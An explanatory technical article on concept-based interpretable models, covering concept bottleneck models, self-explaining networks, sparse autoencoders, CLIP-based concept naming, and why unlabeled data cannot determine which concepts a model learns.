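# Interpretable Models With and Without Concept Labels: What Is Lost When the Labels Are Absent

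## Concept-based models and where their concepts come from

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that bases its predictions on properties a person can name and check. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores the photograph on concepts such as "black wings" or "hooked bill", then predicts the species from those scores. An ordinary neural network also computes intermediate values between the pixels and the species, but those values have no agreed meaning. Researchers build concept-based models so that users can see which concepts contributed to a prediction and correct the ones the model got wrong.

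Researchers were already using intermediate attributes of this kind in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks trained directly on the final answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for deep networks and gave it its current name, usually shortened to CBM. Most later work starts from that set-up.

### The two parts and how they learn

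A concept-based model that identifies bird species might use six concepts: "black wings", "red breast", "white belly", "cone-shaped bill", "striped back" and "webbed feet". For a photograph of a male rose-breasted grosbeak, a North American songbird with a black back, a white belly and a red patch on its breast, the true concept values are (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The concept extractor, g, is a deep network that turns the image x into six scores, such as (0.94, 0.88, 0.79, 0.91, 0.12, 0.02). The label predictor, f, turns those scores into a probability for each species. The whole model computes f(g(x)), and in a strict bottleneck f receives no other information from the photograph. The label predictor is often a single layer of weights, so a user can read off how much each concept score contributed to the prediction for each species.

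Training needs a penalty, or loss, for each kind of mistake. The task loss grows as the model puts less probability on the right species, and the concept loss does the same for each concept score against its human label. A common choice for both is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, a score of 0.9 for a concept that is present costs 0.15, and a score of 0.1 costs 3.3. The two losses then combine:

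total loss = L_task( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

Here y is the correct species, cⱼ is the label for concept j, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight the concepts get relative to the task.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the two parts. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concept values, so f receives g's imperfect scores only once the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first, then holds it fixed and fits f to the scores g produces. Joint training fits both together by minimising the weighted sum. As λ approaches zero, joint training gives an ordinary network trained without regard to the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it gives the sequential model.

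The choice of training method affects accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of test birds, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage to its freedom to modify the concepts to help identify the species. That freedom is a reason to be wary of what its concepts mean, although its average concept error in this experiment (3.1%) was no worse than that of the other two (3.4%). On a second task, grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The suitable value of λ also differs between tasks, with 0.01 used for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

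Concepts can be soft or hard. A soft concept passes f a number, which Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) describe in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* as the model's confidence that the concept is present. A hard concept passes only yes or no. Most models use soft concepts, and some pass the raw score (the logit) without converting it to the range from 0 to 1. When Koh and colleagues converted the scores in their joint bird model, its species error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

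Suppose the grosbeak is in shade and the extractor scores "red breast" at only 0.2. A user who can see the red sets the score to 1, and f recomputes the species. In an intervention like this, a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model updates its task prediction. The intervention changes a number inside the model, not the bird itself. It isn't possible in a network that predicts concepts and species as two parallel outputs, because changing one output doesn't affect the other. A side channel, meaning a direct path from the image to f, makes the effect of an intervention less clear, because f may still respond to the shaded breast in the pixels.

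Interventions require some ad hoc choices. A logit has no natural value for "yes" or "no", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores over the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also grouped related concepts, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept together.

### Information in bits, and completeness

Much of the later argument depends on how much a concept score reveals, which we can define precisely using two quantities from information theory. One is entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually the right guess, and a coin with two heads has none. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome.

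Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose someone calls out heads or tails after the fair coin lands. The call provides one bit of information about the coin if the caller is always right, and none if the caller guesses at random. If the caller is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the call provides 0.53 bits.

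The same arithmetic limits the grosbeak model. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. Six yes-or-no concepts can carry at most six bits, enough to distinguish 64 species, so no label predictor could distinguish all 200 using hard versions of these six concepts. Soft scores avoid this limit because the difference between scores such as 0.88 and 0.79 can also carry information.

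A set of concepts is complete when it holds all the information the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the true concept values C are known, the image X adds almost no information about the task label Y. Real concept sets are usually incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for "scales" lacks information it needs, and it is hard to foresee every concept that a future task will require. As a practical substitute for the formula, *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) scores a concept set by the accuracy that a predictor can reach from the concept scores alone. A high completeness score doesn't show that people can understand the concepts, because a network may have found a sufficient set that makes no sense to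 anyone.

### Four sources of concepts

Training the grosbeak model required someone to label every training photograph for all six concepts. This is the original of four ways to get a model's concepts.

| Source of the concepts | What people supply | Main cost | Do they arrive with names? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for every concept | A yes or no for each concept in each training input | Annotation, multiplied by the number of concepts | Yes, chosen before training |
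| Human labels for some | Labels for part of the data or part of the concept set | A fraction of that annotation | Yes where there are labels; extra concepts have none |
| Labels from an AI model | A list of descriptions, or just the class names | Computing, and the other model's mistakes | Yes, the description is the name |
| No concept labels | Inputs, often with task labels | Interpretation after training | Usually not |

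Partial labelling can mean labelling only some of the inputs or only some of the concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) takes the first approach, using a small number of human annotations to refine concepts that an AI model has already labelled. In the second approach, developers leave spare units in the bottleneck and hope that training will fill them with whatever the named concepts lack.

When an AI model writes the labels, it is usually a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods. The widely used model CLIP converts an image and a phrase such as "a bird with a red breast" into two lists of numbers, and their similarity serves as the concept score. An object detector can instead draw a box around the feature it finds.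 A developer can also ask a vision-language model directly whether the concept is present and record its yes or no. A language model often writes the list of concepts as well, and some of its suggestions are irrelevant or impossible to see in a picture. The term "label-free CBM" is confusing because the method it names needs no human concept labels but still takes its supervision from CLIP.

This route is cheap, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that it may not suit specialised tasks, because it needs concepts that can be expressed in ordinary language and an AI model that already understands the domain.

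Without concept labels, a model has to learn its concepts from another training signal. Self-explaining networks use the task labels, with extra constraints meant to keep the concepts readable. Sparse autoencoders learn by reconstructing another network's internal activity. Sinha and Zhang (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that such methods scale without human effort but leave users to work out what each concept is. Some systems name the concepts afterwards. In Discover-then-Name, a sparse autoencoder finds the concepts and CLIP then names them, so nobody can choose the vocabulary in advance.

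A few recent systems do not fit neatly into the last row of the table. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a generator to write several descriptions of each unlabelled image and improves the generator by self-supervision, so its concepts are in words from the start, without class names or image labels. Names still provide less than labels do, because a phrase like "red breast" records only what a unit is supposed to detect, and checking whether it does requires judgements about particular photographs.

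### Why concept labels are scarce

People use the other three sources mainly because human labels are expensive. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a task with m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. For the bird photographs above, species labels take one judgement per image, or 11,788 in all, while the 312 attributes in the original dataset take about 3.7 million.

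As a result, the field relies on very few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and listed the ten most common datasets. The most common, CUB, appears in 72 papers. The second, a set of animal photographs called AwA2, appears in 22, and the sixth appears in only seven. Nobody designed these datasets for concept supervision, so it is often unclear which concepts matter for the task, how noisy the labels are, or whether the set of concepts is complete. Skirzyński and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks in response, partly to test interventions under controlled conditions.

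Three datasets recur in the research on concept labels:

- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with attributes such as wing colour and bill shape.
- CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 attributes such as "smiling"; researchers typically pick one attribute as the task and use others as concepts.
- Shapes3D holds computer-rendered scenes of a single object in a coloured room, and the generating program fixes the object's shape, size and colour, so the true concept values are known exactly.

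Even paid-for labels can be poor. In CUB, each annotation came from a single crowdworker without birding expertise, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species, then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species. The vote assumes that all birds of a species look alike. A female rose-breasted grosbeak is brown and streaked, but she is labeled as having a red breast if most of the photographs of her species show males. In the knee x-ray data, some labels were missing. Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in patients with established arthritis in at least one knee, and the researchers filled in "absent" for everyone else.

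### Misalignment and leakage

A concept can fail in two ways that are easily confused. One is misalignment, in which the score responds to something other than the property the concept is named after. Koh and colleagues produced this on the knee x-rays by training a joint model with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, so that grading accuracy dominated the loss. The model's scores matched the radiologists' concepts less well, and replacing those scores with the true values slightly increased the grading error. Correct values should help if the scores measure the named properties. Some of the increase may instead have occurred because f was trained on predicted scores, whose spread differs from that of the true values.

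Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that the true concept value does not. Mahinpei and colleagues trained an extractor on images of handwritten digits to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", after removing every four and five from the data. The true answer to both questions was therefore always no, so it carried no information about the digit. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two soft scores. It was right 69% of the time, where the true concept values would have allowed 50%. Joint training cannot explain the result, because the extractor had finished learning before the odd-or-even task was introduced. Checking concept accuracy would not have revealed the leakage, because scores of 0.01 and 0.04 both count as a correct "no", even though the second network can use such small differences to infer something about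 the digit.

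## How models learn concepts without concept labels

A model trained without concept labels still computes a layer of concept scores, but its data doesn't specify what each score should measure. The training losses have to shape that layer instead, and each design combines them differently.

### The self-explaining neural network

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), which many later designs modify. SENN starts from linear regression, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each feature contributed. SENN keeps the weighted sum but replaces the raw features with learned concepts and lets the weights vary from one example to the next.

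The concept encoder does the job of the concept extractor g, turning an image x into a small number of scores. A separate relevance network, θ (theta), takes the same image and produces a weight for each concept and each class. The model then adds up the products:

score for a class = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) · gᵢ(x)

Suppose a network that recognises handwritten digits has one unit for diagonal strokes and another for closed loops. For one image, the concept scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and their weights for the class "7" are 2.0 and −1.5. The strokes contribute 1.8 and the loops −0.15, which gives "7" a score of 1.65. These contributions are the explanation, which a user can check by setting a concept's weight to zero and seeing how much the prediction changes.

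SENN isn't a strict bottleneck, because its relevance network sets the concept weights directly from the input. That network could in principle recognise the digit from the pixels and choose weights that produce the right answer almost regardless of the concept scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that, with unconstrained weights, the model would be nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret, so the quality of the explanation depends on how well the weights are constrained. In their experiments, they nevertheless gave the relevance network a more complex architecture than the concept encoder.

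### What the losses require

The training objective that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write down has three parts:

total loss = L_task + λ · L_stability + ξ · L_reconstruction

Here λ and ξ (xi) set the weights of the stability and reconstruction penalties, respectively. A decoder rebuilds the image from the concept scores alone, and the reconstruction penalty grows with the difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

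They also describe a sparsity constraint, which limits how many concepts are active at once, but the formula has no separate term for it. *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) includes such a term in a later design, as the sum of the absolute values of the concept scores. Any nonzero score then adds to the loss, so the loss is lower when a score that contributes little to the reconstruction is zero.

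The stability penalty keeps the relevance weights nearly constant for similar images. Its logic is easiest to see with one input number and one concept. The output is θ(x)g(x), and by the product rule its rate of change is θ(x)g′(x) + θ′(x)g(x). The first term comes from the change in the concept and the second from the change in its weight. A linear model with a fixed weight would have only the first term, so the penalty is the size of whatever is left after subtracting it. For many pixels and concepts, the same subtraction is:

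L_stability = ‖ ∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x) ‖

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how much the output changes with each pixel, and the Jacobian J(x) measures the same for each concept score. When the value of the stability penalty is close to zero, SENN behaves like an ordinary linear model for images close to x. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adding the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the highest weight tested.

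Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require concepts to have fidelity, diversity and grounding. Fidelity means that the scores preserve the relevant information in the input, which the reconstruction loss promotes. Diversity means that a few concepts with little overlap can represent each input, which sparsity promotes. Grounding means that people can immediately understand each concept. No term in the objective promotes grounding, including the stability penalty, which applies to the relevance weights.

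The researchers ground the concepts after training. For each concept, they collect the few training images with the highest scores, and a person works out what the images have in common. The network is not trained on that judgement, so an uninterpretable set of concepts can have the same loss as an interpretable one.

The example images can still be informative. In the digit experiment, one unit's examples shared a diagonal stroke, mostly in sevens, while another's were mostly stylised twos. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the units responded to dominant colours and patterns such as vertical lines. The network misclassified one deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". This helps diagnose the mistake, but few people would choose background colour as a concept for recognising deer.

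### Later designs and the defects they address

The original SENN takes a lot of computation to train because its stability penalty requires calculating the effect of every pixel on every concept score, and its decoder adds many parameters. Sawada and Nakamura (2022) report in *C-SENN* that the original SENN could not run on their dashcam photographs, which are labeled with possible driving actions such as stopping or turning left. They had already built a version that needed less computation because it dropped the decoder and computed the penalty on an object detector's internal features instead of on pixels. That version's concepts were still hard to interpret in street scenes.

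C-SENN adds contrastive training, which makes concept scores more similar for matching inputs and less similar for non-matching ones. Images with the same driving label count as matches. Another loss compares each photograph with a copy in which white noise covers everything outside the detected objects. This loss favors concepts whose scores are similar for both versions and uncorrelated with the scores of other concepts, which discourages concepts that depend on the background or duplicate one another.

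Sawada and Nakamura measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted actions that were correct with the share of correct actions that the model found. C-SENN averaged 0.618 over four actions, compared with 0.539 for their earlier version and 0.610 for a CBM trained on the dataset's 21 concept labels. C-SENN also had 21 concepts, but their scores correlated little with those labels. One concept unit focused on the right-hand side of objects and another on their base. Sawada and Nakamura see this mismatch as a possible source of new insights. It also shows that a model can predict actions well without using the annotators' concepts.

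Example images don't show which part of a picture a concept responds to. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, a model that locates each concept in the image using a mechanism based on slot attention. BotCL learns a vector for each concept and compares it with the image features at every location, which produces a map of where the concept appears. It then sums the map and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 to get the concept score. A single layer of fixed weights predicts the class from these scores alone, so BotCL doesn't have SENN's side channel.

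Wang and colleagues tested two training signals for discovering concepts. The first, reconstructing the image from its concept scores, worked for handwritten digits, whose strokes appear in predictable positions, but a few dozen scores cannot hold enough information to rebuild a natural photograph. The second is a contrastive loss on pairs of images. It rescales the concept scores to between −1 and 1, multiplies the two images' scores concept by concept and adds up the products. Training pushes this total up if the images belong to the same class and down otherwise. On the CUB bird photographs, accuracy was 74.0% with the contrastive loss and 69.3% with reconstruction.

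BotCL also penalises concepts whose image features vary too much between images, concepts that resemble one another, and scores far from 0 or 1. Increasing the weight on the last penalty reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues explain that scores between 0 and 1 had been carrying extra information, such as the area a concept occupies, which a yes or no cannot convey.

The contrastive loss is described as self-supervision, but it uses the class labels to determine which images match. A male and a female rose-breasted grosbeak belong to the same species, so the loss penalises a unit that responds to the male's red breast but not to the female's streaked brown one. The majority vote behind CUB's concept labels also ignores such differences within a species.

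Developers must also choose the number of concepts before training, and BotCL's training tends to fail when that number is large. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning* (2026) still requires developers to set the maximum number of object slots by hand.

SENN's changing weights also make it impossible to state in general how a concept bears on a class. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) replaces them with fixed weights, so that a feature counts for a class, against it or not at all. The "Q" stands for "quantised" and refers to these weights, while the feature scores remain soft. Fixed weights also remove the need for the computationally demanding stability penalty, so Q-SENN can run on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, where it reached 74.3% accuracy compared with 76.1% for an ordinary network.

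To build the model, Norrenbrock and colleagues train an ordinary network and select 50 of its features. They keep the strongest weights, about five per class, and round them to a common size. Then they retrain the features with those weights fixed and repeat the cycle. With only 50 features for 200 bird species, each feature has to serve several species. Because the weights are equal in size, a high score on a feature supports all of those species equally, which discourages features that detect a single species.

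The rounding made the features more like yes-or-no concepts. On CUB, 80% of features had scores that fell into two distinct clusters, compared with 53% without rounding. But the features matched CUB's human-labelled attributes less closely, with average alignment falling from 3.1 to 2.2 on the researchers' scale, where higher is better.

Sinha, Xiong and Zhang found that self-explaining models often used different concepts for images of the same class, and that the concepts transferred poorly between domains, such as from photographs to drawings. Their contrastive loss is self-supervised in the strict sense that it uses no class labels. It treats altered copies of one image as matches and copies of other images as non-matches.

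They then use class labels to align the domains. For each class, the model maintains a prototype, a set of concept scores that it updates during training:

prototype = μ · (mean scores in the original domain) + (1 − μ) · (mean scores in the new domain)

The means come from randomly sampled images of that class, and μ (mu) sets the influence of the original domain. Images are penalised when their scores lie far from their class prototype. Sinha and colleagues also add a small network that predicts the class from the concept scores without the relevance weights, and include its output in the final prediction. This favours concepts that are informative on their own. However, like class-based contrastive training, the prototypes have the drawback of pushing the male and female grosbeak towards the same scores.

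None of these losses refers to human concepts, so researchers have to check after training whether the units match any. An impossibility theorem shows that unlabelled data cannot guarantee a match without further assumptions.

### Sparse autoencoders

The designs above learn their concepts while learning a task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead starts with a network that someone has already trained and rewrites its internal activity as a few active units from a large set. For a given image, let a be the list of numbers that the network produces at one layer. The SAE computes:

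z = ReLU( W_enc (a − b) + c )

â = W_dec · S(z) + b

The first line is the encoder, which turns a into unit activations z. W_enc is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. S makes the activations sparse, for example by setting all but the largest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, stores a direction for each unit. It reconstructs a as â by scaling each active unit's direction by its activation and adding the results. Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖a − â‖², and uses no task labels.

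Sparsity is essential because an SAE has many more units than there are numbers in a. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct the activity perfectly in countless ways, most of which would mix unrelated properties. When only a few units can be active for each image, units that capture recurring patterns are more useful. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (*ClasSAE*, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 units on CLIP's representations of ImageNet photographs. In one standard version, with 380 active units per photograph, the reconstruction accounted for 97% of the variation in the original activity.

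An SAE can only recover properties that the original network represents. If a network ignores the colour of a bird's breast, training an SAE on it will not produce a unit for that colour. Stępień and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn substantially different sets of units. Archetypal SAEs (2025) aim to make units more repeatable by restricting the directions they can take. Matryoshka SAEs (2025) arrange units in a hierarchy, with smaller sets inside larger ones.

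ClasSAE uses class labels to shape the units. Alongside the SAE, it learns a table of how strongly each unit is associated with each class. A fixed budget, averaging 40 classes per unit, prevents the table from linking every unit to every class. Suppose a photograph of a Siamese cat activates eight units, and the table fully links six of them to that breed. The score for "Siamese cat" is then 6/8, or 0.75. Training adjusts both the table and the encoder to raise the score of the correct class relative to the others.

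Each unit therefore ends training with a list of classes. These are task labels, though, so a unit linked to "Siamese cat" might respond to blue eyes, dark ears or the whole animal. The class signal also makes reconstruction worse. ClasSAE accounted for 93.4% of the variation, compared with 97.3% for the most similar ordinary SAE. When Stępień and colleagues shuffled the class labels at random, the figure was 97.7%, which suggests that the class information, rather than ClasSAE's other additions, caused the decline. SAEmnesia, another 2026 method, trains an ordinary SAE first and then assigns each class to a single unit, whereas ClasSAE allows classes to share units.

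### Naming concepts after training

People can name a concept by inspecting its highest-scoring images, but this is laborious for 50 features and impractical for 16,384. CLIP's similarity scores can automate the work. Norrenbrock and colleagues use it to name Q-SENN's features from a list of candidates, with prompts such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird". For each feature and phrase, they calculate:

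match = Σ over images of (feature score relative to its average) × (CLIP similarity between image and phrase)

They measure the feature score in standard deviations above or below its average. A phrase gets a high total if CLIP scores it as a good match for the images on which the feature is active and a poor match for the others. The phrase with the highest total becomes the feature's name.

To check the names, Norrenbrock and colleagues used CUB's human labels to rank all 312 attributes by how strongly each was associated with a feature. The attribute that CLIP selected ranked 43rd on average, compared with about 156th for a random choice. Among attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, its average rank was 2.7, compared with 7.3 for a random choice. These results are much better than chance, but some names were still far from the best available. The names were more accurate where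 CLIP's match was strong. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that the weakly matched features correspond to properties missing from CUB's list.

*Discover-then-Name* (2024) takes a more direct route that needs no images for the naming step. It trains an SAE on CLIP's own image representations, so each unit's direction in the decoder lies in the same space as CLIP's representations of words. The unit gets the word that points in the most similar direction:

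name of unit i = the word v with the largest cos( wᵢ, t(v) )

Here wᵢ is the unit's direction, t(v) is CLIP's representation of the word, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Developers turn the named units into a CBM by keeping the SAE fixed and training a layer of weights from its unit activations to the classes. They can reuse the same units for another dataset by training a new layer.

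The resulting names range from "maroon" to "conversation". In the examples that accompany the method, the images that most strongly activate a unit generally fit its name, but these examples don't establish how often the names are right. The procedure always picks the nearest word, even if nothing on the list describes the unit. Adding "red breast" to the list does not create a unit that detects red breasts.

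Language models can write fuller descriptions. Stępień and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Paulo and colleagues that explains units in ordinary language and tests the explanations by intervening on the units. In the same year, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the inputs that activate a unit are incomplete, because a unit's meaning also depends on how it affects the network's output. For example, two units could respond to the same images of red-breasted birds but shift the prediction towards different species.

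The methods give users different degrees of control over the vocabulary:

| Method | Training signal | How concepts get names | Can a user choose the vocabulary in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | Task labels, reconstruction, sparsity, stability | People inspect example images | No |
| C-SENN | Task labels, contrastive training, masked images, stability | People inspect heat maps | No |
| BotCL | Task labels, with a contrastive or reconstruction loss | People inspect images and attention maps | No |
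| Q-SENN | Task labels, with a penalty for overlapping features | CLIP matches features to phrases | Only the candidate phrases |
| Sinha and colleagues | Task labels, reconstruction, altered images, class prototypes | Users interpret them | No |
| Ordinary SAE | Reconstruction of a network's activity, sparsity | People or a language model describe them | No |
| *Discover-then-Name* | As for an ordinary SAE, then task labels for the predictor | CLIP finds the nearest word | Only the candidate words |
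| ClasSAE | Reconstruction, sparsity, class labels | Training attaches classes to units | The classes, but not the concepts |

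## Why the training data do not determine which concepts are learned

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Concepts are not identifiable from inputs alone without further assumptions, and adding task labels is enough only for some tasks. A model trained without concept labels could still, in principle, arrive at the human concepts by capturing differences in the data, since birds, for example, differ in size, colour and pattern whether or not anyone annotates them.

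### Learning from inputs alone

The best-known result on this question is a theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). A representation is disentangled if each learned score depends on only one underlying factor, such as an object's size or brightness. The theorem assumes that each image x is generated from a list z, which contains a randomly drawn value for each factor. The model receives only the images.

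The theorem applies when there are at least two factors, they are statistically independent, and their distribution has a density, which means they vary continuously. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions that turn z into a new list of factors, f(z), such that:

- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z
- changing any one of the original factors changes every one of the new factors, almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j)

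Suppose each image shows one object whose size s and brightness b are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rotating this pair of factors by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

u = (s + b) / √2

v = (b − s) / √2

The joint density of s and b is proportional to exp(−(s² + b²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change that distance, because u² + v² = s² + b². The new factors are therefore also independent and standard normal, but neither is a property that people would name. The correlation of u with both size and brightness is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlation of v is about 0.71 with brightness and −0.71 with size.

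A program that draws objects from their size s and brightness b could instead take u and v as inputs, compute the size as (u − v)/√2 and the brightness as (u + v)/√2, and draw the object as before. Both programs would produce the same images equally often, so no one could tell from any number of images which program was used. A model that learned u and v could also reconstruct every image as accurately as one that learned size and brightness.

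The normal distribution makes this example easy because it looks the same from every angle. The proof extends the result to other distributions by converting the factors to normal ones and back:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which gives numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution.
3. Multiply by a matrix that rotates or reflects the factors and has no zero entries, so that each new factor mixes all the old ones.
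4. Reverse step 2 and then step 1.

For example, suppose size and brightness are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an object has a size of 0.84 and a brightness of 0.5. The corresponding normal values are about 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to about 0.76 and 0.24. Over many objects, the new numbers are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, and each gives a different set of mixed factors.

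The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no concepts, which have no density, but they can be ambiguous in a similar way. If we toss two fair coins, "the first coin is heads" and "the second coin is heads" are independent, and each is true half the time. The same is true of "the first coin is heads" and "the coins match". Either pair fully describes the result.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, including Shapes3D. Each model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They compared six kinds, each with a different penalty meant to disentangle the numbers, and trained each kind at six penalty strengths with 50 random starting points per strength. On average, the kind of autoencoder explained 37% of the variance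 in disentanglement scores. The kind and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest.

Some runs scored well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without labels. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels were not consistently related to disentanglement. The researchers also took settings that had worked on one dataset and used them on another. This did at least as well as picking a model at random in 59% of trials with the same disentanglement measure, and in 55% when the measure also changed. All six methods used the same network architecture, so a different one might have done better.

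### Assumptions that can restore identifiability

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have more structure, which a method could exploit. They argue that this requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The model must favour a particular kind of solution, and the data must have been generated in a way that matches that solution.

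The classic example is independent component analysis, which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them. Comon showed in 1994 that this is possible if the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. The reason is easiest to see with two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, which fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, and the new factors are no longer independent, because a value near either end of one restricts the other to values near its middle. Requiring independence therefore recovers the original factors, apart from their order, sign and scale.

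This argument fails if the mixing can be nonlinear, because the four steps in the proof above can bend the square back onto itself. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the sources are not identifiable in the general nonlinear case. The pixels of a photograph are not a linear mixture of properties like size and wing colour, so Comon's result doesn't cover most tasks concept-based models are used for.

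Other assumptions concern how images relate to one another. Suppose we know that two images show objects of the same size but different brightness. Both u and v differ, while s does not, so the pair is evidence against the rotated factors. Locatello and colleagues suggest using such groups of related images, the order of frames in a video, and the results of interacting with objects. They describe grouping as a weak form of supervision, since someone has to know which images belong together.

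The sparsity constraints in SENN and sparse autoencoders can also help separate mixed properties, but only to the extent that human concepts are sparse, with few of them present in each image. A concept such as "has a bill" does not fit this condition because it is true of nearly every bird.

### Task labels with a known rule

Task labels add information that images lack, but they can still leave the concepts ambiguous. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The car's model already contains this rule and only has to learn to detect the two concepts from camera images. It might learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The rule treats both the same way, so the model would still make the right decision for every combination of pedestrians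 and lights, even if the training data included them all.

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model predicts the right labels from the wrong concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that if the rule mapping concepts to labels gives the same label for different concept values, the labels cannot determine the concept extractor, even when the rule is correct and there is unlimited data. An extractor can replace one set of values with the other without changing any prediction.

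The mistake can become dangerous when the rule changes. If engineers reused the extractor in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when a pedestrian was in the road. Even in the ordinary car, the explanation would be wrong, because the model would report a red light whenever it stopped for a pedestrian.

### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept-based models learn the label predictor as well as the concept extractor. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the theory of reasoning shortcuts to these models. They describe each trained model with two functions:

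- α (alpha) takes the true concept values c and returns the values that the extractor predicts for them. Formally, it is the average output of the extractor over all inputs whose true values are c.
- β (beta) takes a set of learned concept values and returns the label that the label predictor gives when it receives those values with certainty.

A model with a definite α and β fits the training data perfectly when β(α(c)) = β\*(c) for every combination c in the data, where β\* is the correct rule. This condition doesn't require α to leave the concepts unchanged or β to equal β\*.

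Some differences between learned and true concepts are harmless. A bird model might list the six grosbeak concepts in a different order, or have a unit that detects the absence of a red breast instead of its presence. As long as the label predictor takes these changes into account, a person could translate the concepts back exactly. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if the learned concepts differ from the true ones only in this way:

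α(c) = ψ(π(c)) and β(k) = β\*(π⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(k)))

Here π changes the order of the concepts, ψ renames the values of each concept separately, and k is a set of learned concept values. In the second equation, the label predictor reverses both changes and then applies the correct rule. Any model that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics is a joint reasoning shortcut.

The main example is a model that sees images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The true concepts are the digits, each from 0 to 9, and the correct rule adds them and checks the result. A simpler solution also works, in which the concept extractor outputs only whether each digit is odd or even, and the label predictor outputs "odd" if the two differ. This gives the right label for every pair of digits, but nobody could use the concepts to tell a 2 from an 8.

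The extractor and the label predictor can also both be wrong in a way that shows up only on new data. Suppose the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never even-odd. The extractor can report 0 for an even digit and 1 for an odd one, and the label predictor can subtract the second number from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs, which are 0, 0 and 1. For an even-odd pair it gives −1, which is wrong.

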